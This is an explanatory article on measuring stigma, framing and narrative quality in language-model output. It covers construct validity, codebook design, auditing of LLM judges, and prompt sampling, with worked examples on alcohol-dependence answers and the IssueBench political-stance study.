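# Measuring Stigma, Framing and Narrative Quality in AI-Generated Text: Validity and Reliability at Scale

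## What an audit of model text measures

An audit of model text is a study of what a language model writes. The auditor sends the model a set of requests, collects the responses, labels each one by written rules, and uses the labels to estimate how common a property is. A short script can label some properties, such as the number of words in an answer or whether it includes a telephone number. Stigma, framing and narrative quality are harder to label because a reader has to interpret the text, and two careful readers may disagree.

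Suppose an auditor has 10,000 answers to questions about alcohol dependence, half from each of two models. She wants to know how often the answers stigmatise people who depend on alcohol, and whether one model's answers do so more often than the other's.

Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* describes a smaller audit of this kind by physicians at the Boston hospital group. They gave 14 models 60 prompts about alcohol and drug use and checked the responses against language guidelines from two US health institutes. They found stigmatising language in 35.4% of the responses, and in 6.3% when the prompts included extra instructions meant to prevent it. Longer responses contained such language more often. Models may use stigmatising terms at a higher rate when they write at length, or a long answer may simply have more room for one. In the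 second case, the wordier of the auditor's two models would score worse even if both used such terms at the same rate per word.

### Why a word list is not enough

The easiest way to label the 10,000 answers is to search them for terms such as "addict" and "junkie". This would miss a condescending answer that uses none of those terms, such as one that advises a family not to expect sensible decisions from someone who drinks. It would also flag a helpful answer that explains why "addict" is a hurtful word.

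Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested language models on pairs of texts, one of which made a hateful or false claim while the other repeated its words to rebut it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the rebuttals to hate speech and 23% of the rebuttals to misinformation.

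Models newer than GPT-4 also find stigma where experts do not. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 470 news and Reddit texts about mental health conditions, including alcoholism. Expert annotators had found stigma in 19% of the texts, but GPT-5.5 flagged about 57% when given no definition of stigma. Adding a one-sentence definition lowered GPT-5.5's rate to about 39% but raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's from about 24% to 41%.

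*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how much context matters by comparing a keyword search with a language model trained on labelled hospital notes. On the full test set, the search had a macro F1 of 0.68 and the model 0.97. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged notes that are stigmatising) with recall (the share of stigmatising notes that are flagged), and macro F1 averages the result over stigmatising and harmless notes. On only the notes that contained a term on the keyword list, some of which used it innocently (as in a "junky" cough), the search scored 0.34 and the model 0.90. A method that flags every note in such a set never recognises a harmless one, so its macro F1 cannot exceed 0.5.

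### Three properties and two ways of labelling

Baes and colleagues follow the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan, who define stigma as existing where labelling, stereotyping, separation, status loss and discrimination occur together. Framing means selecting and emphasising some aspects of an issue over others. For example, a text can present heavy drinking as an illness, a crime or a failure of will without stating anything false. Narrative quality is how well a text works as a story, including its plot, characters and prose.

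Social scientists have long studied properties like these. In the early twentieth century, mass-circulation newspapers created a demand for quantitative study of the printed word. The resulting method, content analysis, sorts texts into categories by systematic rules. Bernard Berelson's 1952 definition limited it to the "manifest content" of communication. Condescension is often implicit, so the rules must also guide the reader's inferences. In an audit, human coders work from a codebook of definitions, decision rules and examples.

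The newer method is the LLM judge, a language model that receives the rules and a text and returns a label or a score. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) note in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that judges can also supply an explanation. Judges are attractive because they save coders' time. At two minutes an answer, one coder would need more than 330 hours to read the 10,000 answers once.

Auditors often combine human labelling with a model judge. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) labelled 100 examples of model reasoning by hand and checked Claude Opus 4.5's labels against them. Claude reached an F1 of 93.3% and then labelled the full collection, which had 336 items for each model studied.

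### Reliability and validity

A construct is the property that an audit aims to measure, such as stigma. An operationalisation is the set of rules and procedures that turns the construct into labels or scores. The same construct can be operationalised in many ways. The Boston physicians worked from guidelines on language. Annotators for *SDARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how models detect and respond to stigma in conversation, ask whether a response produces, accepts or reinforces stigma, and they mark stigma as absent when the response pushes back or stays neutral. These methods can give different results for the same answer, such as "Alcoholism is a treatable illness, and asking for help is no weakness." A coder using the hospital's list of terms would flag this answer because the list includes "alcoholism" as outdated, but a coder using the *SDARE-Bench* rules would not. Both would report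 their totals as rates of stigma.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurement of the same text gives the same result. Validity, or more fully construct validity, is the degree to which scores reflect the construct and not something correlated with it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain measurement error with the example of a person's height. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the truth. With a term added for systematic error, the *n*th score is

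score*ₙ* = true value + *b* + *eₙ*

where *b* is the part of the error that stays the same from one reading to the next and *eₙ* is the part that varies at random. Averaging many scores removes *eₙ* and leaves *b* in place. Chehbouni and colleagues accordingly assign random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

An auditor comparing two models can tolerate systematic error if *b* is the same for both, because it cancels when she subtracts one average score from the other. But *b* often differs. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. If one model's chatty style affects the judge's scores, it would distort the comparison in the same way, and the auditor could not tell the distortion from a difference in stigma.

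A measure can be perfectly reliable and have no validity. A script that counts the letters in each answer and reports the total as a stigma score will always give the same score for the same answer, but it measures length rather than stigma. Given what the Boston team found about long responses, the score might even correlate with the physicians' labels.

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) reports a study in which a language model scored 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI for concern about safety, rights and explainability. The organisations and individuals behind the submissions had also rated these concerns in a survey. Five runs of the model agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical scores. The correlations between the model's scores and the survey answers ranged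 from only 0.03 to 0.18. Some of that gap has a source other than model error, because a lobby group may stress a danger in public that it rates as modest in a questionnaire. The result is therefore strong evidence against reading the scores as private attitudes, but much weaker evidence that the model misread the texts.

Agreement between human raters and a model does not show that their ratings are valid, because both can make the same mistake. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes an experiment in which human raters and ChatGPT judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

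### Kinds of validity evidence

Establishing validity takes more than one test. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and describe seven kinds of evidence for it, four of which matter most for audits of text.

| Kind of evidence | Question | Example for the answers on alcohol dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the rules cover all the important parts of the construct, and only those? | A codebook with rules for insults but none for blame or pity leaves out part of stigma. |
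| Convergent | Do the scores agree with an accepted measure of the same construct? | The judge's labels match those of trained coders on a random subset of answers. |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of other constructs where they should? | A grim but respectful answer about liver failure scores high on negative sentiment and low on stigma. |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict something outside the measure that ought to go with the construct? | Patients who read high-scoring answers say more often that they felt judged. |

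The other three kinds are face validity (the scores look plausible), hypothesis validity (they agree with what researchers already know about the construct) and consequential validity (which concerns the effects of using the scores).

Researchers rely heavily on convergent evidence. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined every paper in eight leading journals that had used a language model to measure a social concept, and found 27 papers with 50 measurement tasks. Those papers checked convergent validity for 38 of the tasks and reported no validation for 8. Convergent evidence is only as good as the comparison measure. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two systems for predicting crime will tend to agree if both rely on arrest records, even though both miss crimes that never led to an arrest. A judge and a team of coders would agree for a similar reason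 if their ratings all depended on the word "alcoholic".

Discriminant evidence can expose such a shortcut. Baes and colleagues ran sentiment, toxicity and hate speech classifiers on their texts and found that none captured mental health stigma well. An auditor who uses a toxicity score because it is available is therefore measuring something other than stigma.

### How the vocabulary reached AI evaluation

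Psychologists, educational researchers and political scientists had worked with these terms for decades before many computer scientists took an interest. Jacobs and Wallach brought them into the study of algorithmic fairness, arguing that many of the harms in that literature arise from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation. Their clearest example is software that US health-care providers used to pick patients for extra support. The developers wanted to find the patients who most needed care and used the cost of care as a proxy. But a patient with poor access to doctors costs less than an equally sick patient with good access. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs differed in health.

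Six years later, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, using a four-level framework from political science. The background concept is the range of meanings that people attach to a term. The systematised concept is the explicit definition an evaluator chooses. Instruments are the procedures that apply the definition, such as annotation guidelines or classifiers, and measurements are the results.

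They give the example of text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might name the groups of interest, define demeaning text by patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and only then decide who will count the patterns and how. Because the definition is separate from the counting method, people with no technical training can dispute it. Members of the groups might object, for instance, that the patterns leave out calling disabled people "inspirational".

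Wallach and her co-authors complain that machine learning evaluators tend to jump from the background concept straight to an instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models. Both gave only broad definitions and left crowdworkers to decide questions such as whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Some colleagues reply that they already validate against labelled data, but Wallach and her co-authors answer that this covers one narrow kind of validity.

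The paper is an argument with worked examples. It contains no experiment showing that evaluations built this way are more accurate, and it acknowledges that the framework is no panacea. There is better evidence that the fault it describes is common. Desai and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the position paper, found that in 29 of their 50 tasks the researchers had given the model only a word or short phrase for the concept. The DeepSeek result suggests that longer definitions do not reliably improve a model's labels. Desai and colleagues accept this, but think a definition is useful mainly because nobody can check whether the labels are right without one.

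### The steps of an audit

An audit has five steps: define, sample, code, check and estimate. A different error can enter at each.

If an auditor defines stigma as a list of bad words, the audit will miss condescension that uses none of them. Collecting more answers or using better coders will not fix this.

How an audit samples conversations determines which kind of use its final rate describes. Wallach and colleagues separate typical use of a system from adversarial use, in which people try to provoke bad output. Questions an auditor writes herself may resemble neither. She also cannot simply replay users' conversations with an older model, because what people type next depends on the answer they just received.

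Human coders tire and interpret rules differently, and model judges are sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Pita compares studies in which GPT-4 labelled comments for moral themes. When asked about each theme separately, GPT-4 found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as concerning authority. When the prompt presented all the themes together, it applied the authority label far too often.

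Checking a judge requires human labels, which also contain errors. Baes and colleagues' annotators, all stigma specialists, initially agreed 66% of the time on whether a text contained stigma. Sethi and colleagues had an addiction expert review 93 notes that their trained model had apparently flagged by mistake, and the original label turned out to be wrong in 10 of them.

Estimation turns labels into rates and comparisons, which even small labelling error rates can distort substantially. Suppose that 5% of the 10,000 answers truly stigmatise, and that the judge correctly labels 90% of both the stigmatising answers and the others. It will flag 450 of the 500 stigmatising answers along with 950 harmless ones, for an apparent rate of 14%. If the answers are independent of one another, the usual margin of error on that figure is less than one percentage point, because it accounts for sampling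 error but not for the judge's mistakes.

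## Turning a concept into coding rules

The other four steps of an audit depend on how the auditor defines the property. The four-level framework that Wallach and colleagues applied to AI evaluation comes from *Measurement Validity* (2001), by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. From top to bottom, its levels are the background concept, the systematised concept, indicators and scores. Wallach and colleagues call the last two instruments and measurements. Most of Adcock and Collier's examples concern democracy, which also has competing meanings, and they show how a measure can go wrong between each level and the next.

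### From concept to score

A researcher has to make a choice when moving from the background concept to the systematised concept. The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy by its procedures and left out social and economic outcomes. Critics who want those outcomes included disagree with him about the concept, and checking the scores cannot settle that disagreement. Adcock and Collier therefore judge validity only against the systematised concept. They advise researchers to justify their choice by the goals of the study, without claiming that it is the only meaning the word allows, and to go beyond a one-sentence definition. An auditor of stigma has to make and justify the same kind of choice about whether pity counts as stigma.

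Indicators can omit part of the systematised concept or measure something outside it. Several scholars included universal suffrage in their definition of democracy but used indicators that considered only whether men could vote. One index measured political competition by the share of votes won by parties other than the largest, and critics objected that this partly measures the structure of the party system.

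When coders use indicators to assign scores, they can misapply a sound rule, or the same rule can mean different things in different places. Researchers who compared political participation in five countries found that party membership meant roughly the same thing in four but not in the United States, so they counted campaign work there instead. Likewise, an auditor who compares English and Spanish answers cannot assume that a translated rule picks out equivalent text.

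Researchers can also revise a definition after seeing the scores it produces. For example, some Central and South American governments had won reasonably free elections but had little authority over their armed forces. Procedural definitions classified them as democracies, which seemed wrong, so scholars added the condition that an elected government must have real power to rule. Adcock and Collier call such a change a "friendly amendment." Pilot coding of model answers often leads to similar changes in definitions.

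### The parts of a codebook

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) reduces measurement to a template: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Sampling determines the population, and the codebook must specify the concept, the instances and the amount.

The unit of coding is the piece of text that receives a label, which may be a sentence, a passage or a whole response. Suppose that each sentence in an answer has a 1% chance of blaming the drinker, independently of the others. An answer of *n* sentences then contains at least one blaming sentence with probability 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*, or about 10% for ten sentences and 33% for forty. If one model writes ten-sentence answers and another writes forty-sentence answers, the second will have about three times the share of blaming answers, even though the expected share of blaming sentences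 is the same for both. The share of answers is useful for estimating how often readers meet any blame, and the share of sentences for comparing how the models write. Coders who label sentences still need to read the whole answer, because it may report a view in one sentence and reject it in the next.

Categories can be exclusive, so that each unit gets one label, or independent, so that the same answer can be labeled as both blaming and pitying. Each category needs a definition, inclusion rules and exclusion rules. The exclusion rules matter most for text that resembles the category but belongs elsewhere. Boundary cases are worked examples of text that only just falls inside or outside a category, each with a decision and a reason.

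A residual category, which takes text that fits no other category, should separate relevant text from irrelevant text, because a growing amount of relevant text there suggests that the codebook lacks a category. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026), a study of codebooks written by language models, used a residual code for relevant text that fit no other category and an empty label for irrelevant text.

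A coding rule can record whether a feature is present (does the answer blame the person at all?) or how intense it is (how harshly?). A binary label is enough for presence, but intensity needs a graded scale with every level defined, or each coder will draw the line between "mild" and "severe" in a different place. Frequency is a poor substitute for intensity, since three mild remarks may do less harm than one cruel one. Whether a category can be graded at all is open to dispute. When Tamme and colleagues had models write codebooks for the same interviews about employee engagement, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 15 of its 16 categories as gradable, while DeepSeek v4-pro marked none of its 27 as gradable.

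### A worked example

Suppose the auditor of the 10,000 answers on alcohol dependence tells two coders to mark any answer that "blames the person". They read the sentence "If he loved his children, he would have stopped by now." One coder marks it for its tone. The other does not, because the word "fault" never appears. They also disagree about "He has to take responsibility for his recovery" and about an answer that mentions the belief that drinkers have only themselves to blame and then rejects it. The instruction settles none of these cases. A fuller entry might look like this:

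| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Unit | The whole answer, read together with the user's question. One qualifying passage is enough. |
| Definition | The answer presents a person's alcohol dependence, continued drinking or relapse as that person's fault. |
| Include | Explanations by weak will, selfishness, bad character or lack of love; statements that the person deserves the consequences; agreement with a user who expresses such a view. |
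| Exclude | Causes given without a judgement ("years of heavy drinking raise the risk"); advice about what to do next; blame for a separate act, such as driving drunk; blame that the answer reports in order to reject it. |
| Boundary cases | "He has to take responsibility for his recovery": no, because it concerns what he does next. "He still drinks because he won't take responsibility": yes, because it explains his drinking by a fault in him. |
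| Label | 1 for present, 0 for absent. If the rules do not decide the case, write "unclear" and copy out the passage. |

The sentence about the children now gets a 1 because it attributes continued drinking to a lack of love, while the rejected belief gets a 0.

To test whether people would apply the entry the same way, the auditor can give it to two coders who have never discussed it and ask them to note which clause decided each case. When their labels differ, the wording is ambiguous if they cited the same clause, and the clauses conflict if they cited different ones. Either way, the auditor should revise the codebook and test it again on new answers, preferably with new coders. Revision can go on for a long time. The *Codebook for Discursive Actor Attribution Analysis* (Roose, Kousis and colleagues, 2015), a guide to coding public attributions of responsibility, had reached version 11.0.

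Someone might object that telling a dependent person to take responsibility is itself stigmatising. That is a dispute about the systematised concept, and the boundary case at least lets critics see the auditor's choice.

More rules do not always make a better measure. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) points out that a mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, is easier to repeat than a holistic judgement, which leaves more to the reader, but usually strays further from the concept.

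### Conventions that stay unwritten

Trained coders can agree well with each other even when the codebook is poor, because they settle difficult cases in conversation and remember the outcome. A codebook by the political scientist Tom Hunter sorts what European leaders say about EU summits into four categories: claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) says Hunter reported a Krippendorff's alpha (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.78 after several rounds of coder training and codebook refinement. When Eddie Yang and colleagues had independent coders apply the published codebook, alpha was only about 0.43.

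The two figures come from separate exercises, so differences between the coders or the samples may explain part of the gap. Tai and Li cautiously conclude that some of the boundaries may depend on training or conventions that readers cannot recover from the published text. A model judge is in the same position as the independent coders because it has not had that training.

Nakamura and colleagues had three human coders and 13 models apply identical codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. The human coders did not discuss hard cases, so that they would not develop shared readings that the models lacked. When the researchers clarified an underspecified codebook, agreement rose both among the humans and between humans and models.

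### Auditing the codebook

When a judge disagrees with a human label, the judge may have misapplied a clear rule, the rule may be flawed, or the label may be wrong. Tai and Li designed an audit to distinguish these cases before a researcher labels a large collection. It requires human-labeled texts, split into a development set for diagnosis and a held-out set for testing, and has five steps.

**Screen the categories.** The model labels the development set, and the researcher computes precision *Pₖ*, recall *Rₖ* and F1 for each category *k* against the human labels. The audit nominates the category with the lowest F1 if it is clearly below the next lowest. It also nominates the category with the largest gap, in either direction, between precision and recall,

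*Aₖ* = *Pₖ* − *Rₖ*

if the 95% interval for that gap excludes zero. A positive *Aₖ* means that the model uses the category too rarely, and a negative one that it uses it too freely.

**Localise the errors.** A table of human labels against model labels shows which categories the model confuses with the nominated one.

To find the cause of each pattern of error, a researcher reads five to ten of the affected texts. If the written rule clearly supports the human label, the model made an error. If the rule supports the model's label, or if similar texts carry different human labels, the reference labels are the problem. If the rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory and a clarification would fix it, the codebook has a defect. If only a new criterion could decide the case, the question is substantive and experts on the subject should answer it.

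The researcher rewrites an entry only if it has a codebook defect and the same faulty clause turns up in most of the texts reviewed.

In the test step, the model labels the held-out set under the old and new codebooks. The researcher cannot use these results to revise the codebook further, because rewording it until the score rose would fit it to the held-out set.

Tai and Li ran the audit with Llama-3.3-70B on two codebooks. One sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types, and they used 573 reports for development and held out 1,045. The other is Hunter's, for which they used 172 statements for development and held out 321.

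Other was the weakest category in the violence codebook, with an F1 of 0.40. The model labelled 30% of the reports that belonged in Other as Assassination. The codebook defined Other mainly as whatever fitted nowhere else. Its definition of Assassination required deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended the category to any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li specified what belongs in Other and restricted the clarification to victims who had been deliberately targeted.

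They did not revise the rule for another weak category, government attacks on civilians. The model found only 46% of these attacks, but the human labels were inconsistent. Of six similar reports about security forces attacking or destroying suspected militants' houses and hideouts, three were labeled as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on armed groups. Rewriting the rule to match such labels would have raised the score without improving the measure.

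When applying Hunter's codebook, the model overused the descriptive category. Human coders judged that 29 of the 70 statements it labelled descriptive assigned credit or blame. One clause in the codebook classed statements that Europe "must" or "should" act as descriptive, while guidance elsewhere let leaders' statements about future actions count as claiming credit. The revised codebook bases the label on whom a statement credits, regardless of tense.

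| Category | Held-out F1, original | Held-out F1, revised | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: Other | 0.429 | 0.535 | +0.106 (0.031 to 0.185) |
| Violence: Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 | +0.033 (−0.027 to 0.088) |
| Violence: Riot | 0.725 | 0.771 | +0.046 (0.005 to 0.090) |
| Violence: average of all twelve | 0.731 | 0.734 | +0.003 (−0.011 to 0.017) |
| Summits: sharing credit | 0.589 | 0.653 | +0.064 (0.017 to 0.115) |
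| Summits: claiming credit | 0.709 | 0.748 | +0.038 (0.000 to 0.079) |
| Summits: shifting blame | 0.682 | 0.711 | +0.030 (0.000 to 0.101) |
| Summits: descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 | −0.018 (−0.063 to 0.023) |
| Summits: average of all four | 0.651 | 0.679 | +0.029 (0.000 to 0.060) |

The repairs helped where Tai and Li targeted them, but the averages for the violence codebook barely show the improvement. The repairs also lowered held-out recall for attacks on civilians, which was already low, from 0.33 to 0.26.

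A further test checks whether the model follows the definitions or relies on the category names. Tai and Li replaced every name with a code such as L001 without changing the rules. On the development set, F1 for Other fell from 0.40 to 0.24, so the model had been relying partly on the ordinary meaning of the word. After the revisions, F1 with the codes rose to 0.42, which suggests that the new rules supplied some of the information the name had provided. The names made little difference for Hunter's codebook.

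Riot showed the opposite pattern, with an F1 of 0.67 when the model was given the category's name and 0.80 when it was not. Tai and Li did not edit the Riot entry and describe its later improvement as a spillover. But their new text for the Other category includes a note that a clash between groups is a riot even if it is not political. If the model had been interpreting the word "riot" too narrowly, this note would have corrected that, which would also explain why Riot improved only when the model was given the name.

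A second model, Gemma-4-31B, also did better with the revised violence codebook, but it did not reproduce Llama's gains on the summit statements. Tai and Li then wrote a clarification based on Gemma's errors. It raised Gemma's F1 for sharing credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average across the four categories by 0.035. A clause that helps one model but hinders another may tune the prompt to the first model more than it clarifies the rule. Tai and Li recommend testing a revision on the model that will do the labelling. They also caution that a higher F1 shows only that the model reproduces the human labels better, and that independent human coders would be a stronger test of the new wording.

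The held-out set has to be large enough to reveal a repair. If a revision corrects *d* of the *n* texts in a category and spoils none, recall rises by *d*/*n*, with a standard error of about √*d*/*n*. The ratio of the two is √*d*. It must reach about 2.8 for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, so *d* must be about 8. An error that affects a share *p* of the category therefore calls for roughly

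*n* ≈ 8/*p*

texts. If a faulty clause affects 2% of blaming answers, the auditor needs about 400 blaming answers to test a new one. If only 5% of all answers blame anyone, she would have to label 8,000 at random to find them.

### Codebooks written by language models

An auditor can also ask a language model to draft the rules. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes using AI to help turn a broad concept into an explicit specification made of patterns with slots to fill. For blame, a pattern might link a slot for the behaviour (drinking, relapse) to a slot for the alleged fault (selfishness, weak will). Nakamura and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to help draft codebooks from descriptions in published articles, then checked each part against its source. In both cases, the model starts from a concept that people have already chosen.

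Tamme and colleagues studied what happens when the model chooses the categories itself. Their eight-step framework compares models on two tasks, creating a codebook and applying one:

1. Fix the collection of texts and divide it into units once, so that coders cannot disagree about where a passage begins.
2. Give every model the same sample to work from.
3. Have each model write a codebook with the same required parts.
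4. Pair each model's own codebook with one shared codebook.
5. Have each model code all the units several times with both.
6. Compare the codebooks' structure, the share of units they cover, and agreement within and between models.
7. Measure how evenly the coders use the shared categories.
8. Relate the differences to the study's conclusions and pick out cases for human review.

They applied it to 668 workplace interviews on six themes, divided into 13,166 units. Eight models from five companies each wrote a codebook for every theme from the same 15 interviews, for 48 codebooks in total. Claude Opus 4.8's codebook was the shared one for each theme. Each model coded everything three times under each condition, for a total of 270 runs.

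The codebooks differed in both the number of categories and how they divided a subject. GPT-4.1 averaged 15 categories per theme and DeepSeek v4-pro averaged 25. For remarks about workload in one set of interviews, Opus had separate categories for working hours, protected time and recovery, and stress or energy, among others. GPT-4.1 divided the subject into work intensity, priority-setting and fragmentation. A researcher counting remarks about stress could get the total directly from Opus's categories but not from GPT-4.1's. Some of this variation may be chance, since each model wrote only one codebook per theme and might produce different categories on a second attempt.

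Each model applied its own codebook consistently, with an average alpha between 0.76 and 0.92 across repeated runs. Agreement between different models on the shared codebook was lower, from 0.66 to 0.72 depending on the theme. Five of the seven models other than Opus were slightly more consistent with Opus's categories than with their own, so writing the codebook gave a model no clear advantage in applying it.

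High agreement between runs is weak evidence that the categories are good. Repeated runs of one model share the same training and can repeat the same mistake. Part of the agreement also comes from uncoded text, because two empty labels count as a match. The models left between a quarter and two-fifths of the units uncoded when they used their own codebooks.

Agreement measures only how consistently coders apply the categories they have. If a model drafted a stigma codebook with no entry for blame, every run could label every answer the same way and the audit would still miss the sentence about the children. To find that gap, someone has to compare the codebook with the definition of stigma and read some of the unlabeled answers. Tamme and colleagues had no human analysis to compare with, so they do not say which of the 48 codebooks is best.

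## Sampling prompts and responses

Suppose the auditor reports that 12% of answers stigmatise people who depend on alcohol. She has to say which population of prompts that rate describes. If 4% of answers to factual questions stigmatise and 30% of answers to angry relatives do, the same model has a rate of 6.6% when there are nine factual questions for every message from an angry relative, and 17% when the two are equally common.

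A researcher also has to say whether she is counting prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. A user receives one response at a time, so the rate per response is the one that matters for use, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

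### Where prompts come from

| Source | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of real use | How common a property is for the users and period in the log | Rates for other users, or for topics that rarely come up |
| Templates crossed with topics | Differences between topics, framings and models on matched requests | Rates in real use, unless the auditor knows how common each kind of request is |
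| Prompts written by a language model | The same differences, with more natural wording | Rates in real use, for the same reason |
| Expert vignettes | Behaviour in cases that experts consider important | How often such cases arise |
| Prompts written to provoke failure | Whether a failure can happen, and what triggers it | How often it happens when nobody is trying |

Logs contain real requests, but each log has its own population of users. WildChat's users, for example, agreed to have their conversations collected in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most subjects are also rare in logs. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) pooled 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections and identified 32,100 (1.8%) as political. In the paper's earlier version (2025), political prompts made up 1.3% of the largest collection and 37.9% of PRISM, which researchers had assembled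 to study how people's preferences about model behaviour differ.

Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, searched the political prompts for every combination of six topics, three kinds of task and three user stances. Only 7 of the 54 combinations had more than 50 prompts. Chalkidis found nine requests for help with writing about immigration, and four prompts of any kind about the recent conflict between the US, Israel and Iran, which most of the logs predate.

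A vignette is a short invented case, such as a pregnant woman asking whether to tell her midwife that she drinks. Clinicians can include the situations where contempt would do the most harm, even if no log contains them. Because the cases are not a random sample of real requests, a rate of 12% across 60 vignettes applies only to those 60. The rate for provocative prompts also depends on how skilful and persistent their writers were.

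### IssueBench

IssueBench fills templates with issues drawn from chat logs, which makes its prompts both controlled and realistic. Each prompt joins a writing request, such as "write a blog about", to a political issue, such as "AI regulation". To find the issues, Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the political prompts in the logs and used software to group similar ones into 396 clusters. They discarded clusters of spam, very toxic requests, text formats and forecasts, which left 212 issues. Each issue has a neutral framing ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad").

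The templates come from 8,700 political prompts in which users asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each prompt with a slot and removed words that favored a side. They kept the original spelling, including misspellings such as "poeem". This produced 3,916 distinct templates and 3,916 × 212 × 3 = 2,490,576 prompts.

The experiments used 1,000 of the templates, which produced 636,000 prompts. In November 2024 the team tested two Llama-3.1 models, three Qwen-2.5 models, two OLMo-2 models and GPT-4o-mini. They sampled five responses per prompt at temperature 1 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word). In July 2025 they added Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-v3, with one response per prompt at temperature 0.

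A judge, Llama-3.1-70B, labelled each response on a five-point scale from only positive to only negative, or as a refusal. The team chose it from 13 models by comparing each model's labels with human labels for 500 pilot responses, on which the two annotators disagreed only 14 times. The judge's macro F1 was 0.77 on the pilot set and 0.78 on 900 later responses labelled by the lead author. It almost never labelled support as opposition, but it often mislabelled neutral text. In the later set, it labelled 34 of 157 neutral responses as leaning to one side and 34 leaning responses as neutral. These errors cancel in the total, but may not for a single issue on which most responses are neutral.

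Even with neutral framing, at least half of each model's responses had the same stance label on most of the 212 issues, from 156 issues for Llama-3.1-8B to 180 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini was mostly neutral on 69 issues, including the ethics of abortion, and leaned consistently one way on 111. Some of these leanings were uncontroversial, such as opposing domestic violence, but it also favoured gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided. GPT-4o-mini usually took the side the prompt asked for, writing consistently positive text for 167 positively framed issues and consistently negative text for 197 negatively framed ones. The stronger a model's default stance on an issue, the harder it was to steer the model away from that stance.

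The models took very similar stances. Röttger and colleagues compared their stance distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average across issues was below 0.03 for every pair of models. The largest differences concerned Chinese politics, which Qwen and DeepSeek treated less critically than the others. A voting website had US data on 20 issues, and the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of them. The website's voters are volunteers, and the 20 issues are not a representative sample of US politics.

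IssueBench gives every combination of template and issue equal weight, although real users ask about some issues far more than others. Its results therefore describe how models respond to an evenly weighted set of writing requests. They provide little evidence about how models respond when people ask for facts or advice.

The team also tested how many templates such an audit needs by comparing each issue's stance distribution on smaller random sets with its distribution on all 1,000 templates. With 250 templates, the average divergence was 0.001, compared with about 0.003 between models of the same family. Using one response per prompt instead of five made a negligible difference. They recommend about 250 templates with one response each at temperature 0, which reduces the number of responses by a factor of 20.

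That recommendation suits common properties better than rare ones. If 5% of answers on a topic are stigmatising, 250 prompts will yield about 12 of them, and the estimated rate will have a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. That is too wide to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 7%.

### When the template supplies the answer

Chalkidis tested whether templates change the stance they are supposed to measure. He crossed 150 templates with six topics, filling the slots with text he had written in one neutral and two one-sided versions. He then had Claude Opus 4.8 write an equally large set of prompts for the same topics, tasks and stances, with real prompts as examples. Three people ranked sets of one real, one templated and one model-written prompt by how likely a real person was to type them. The real prompts were ranked first 39% of the time, the model-written ones 36% and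 the templated ones 25%.

GPT 5.4 mini then answered the templated and model-written prompts, and three judges rated the lean of each answer from −2 to 2. For prompts meant to be neutral, the average lean for a topic and task was 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with model-written prompts. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total gap. The neutral text inserted into the templates for the war was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which suggests who is at fault.

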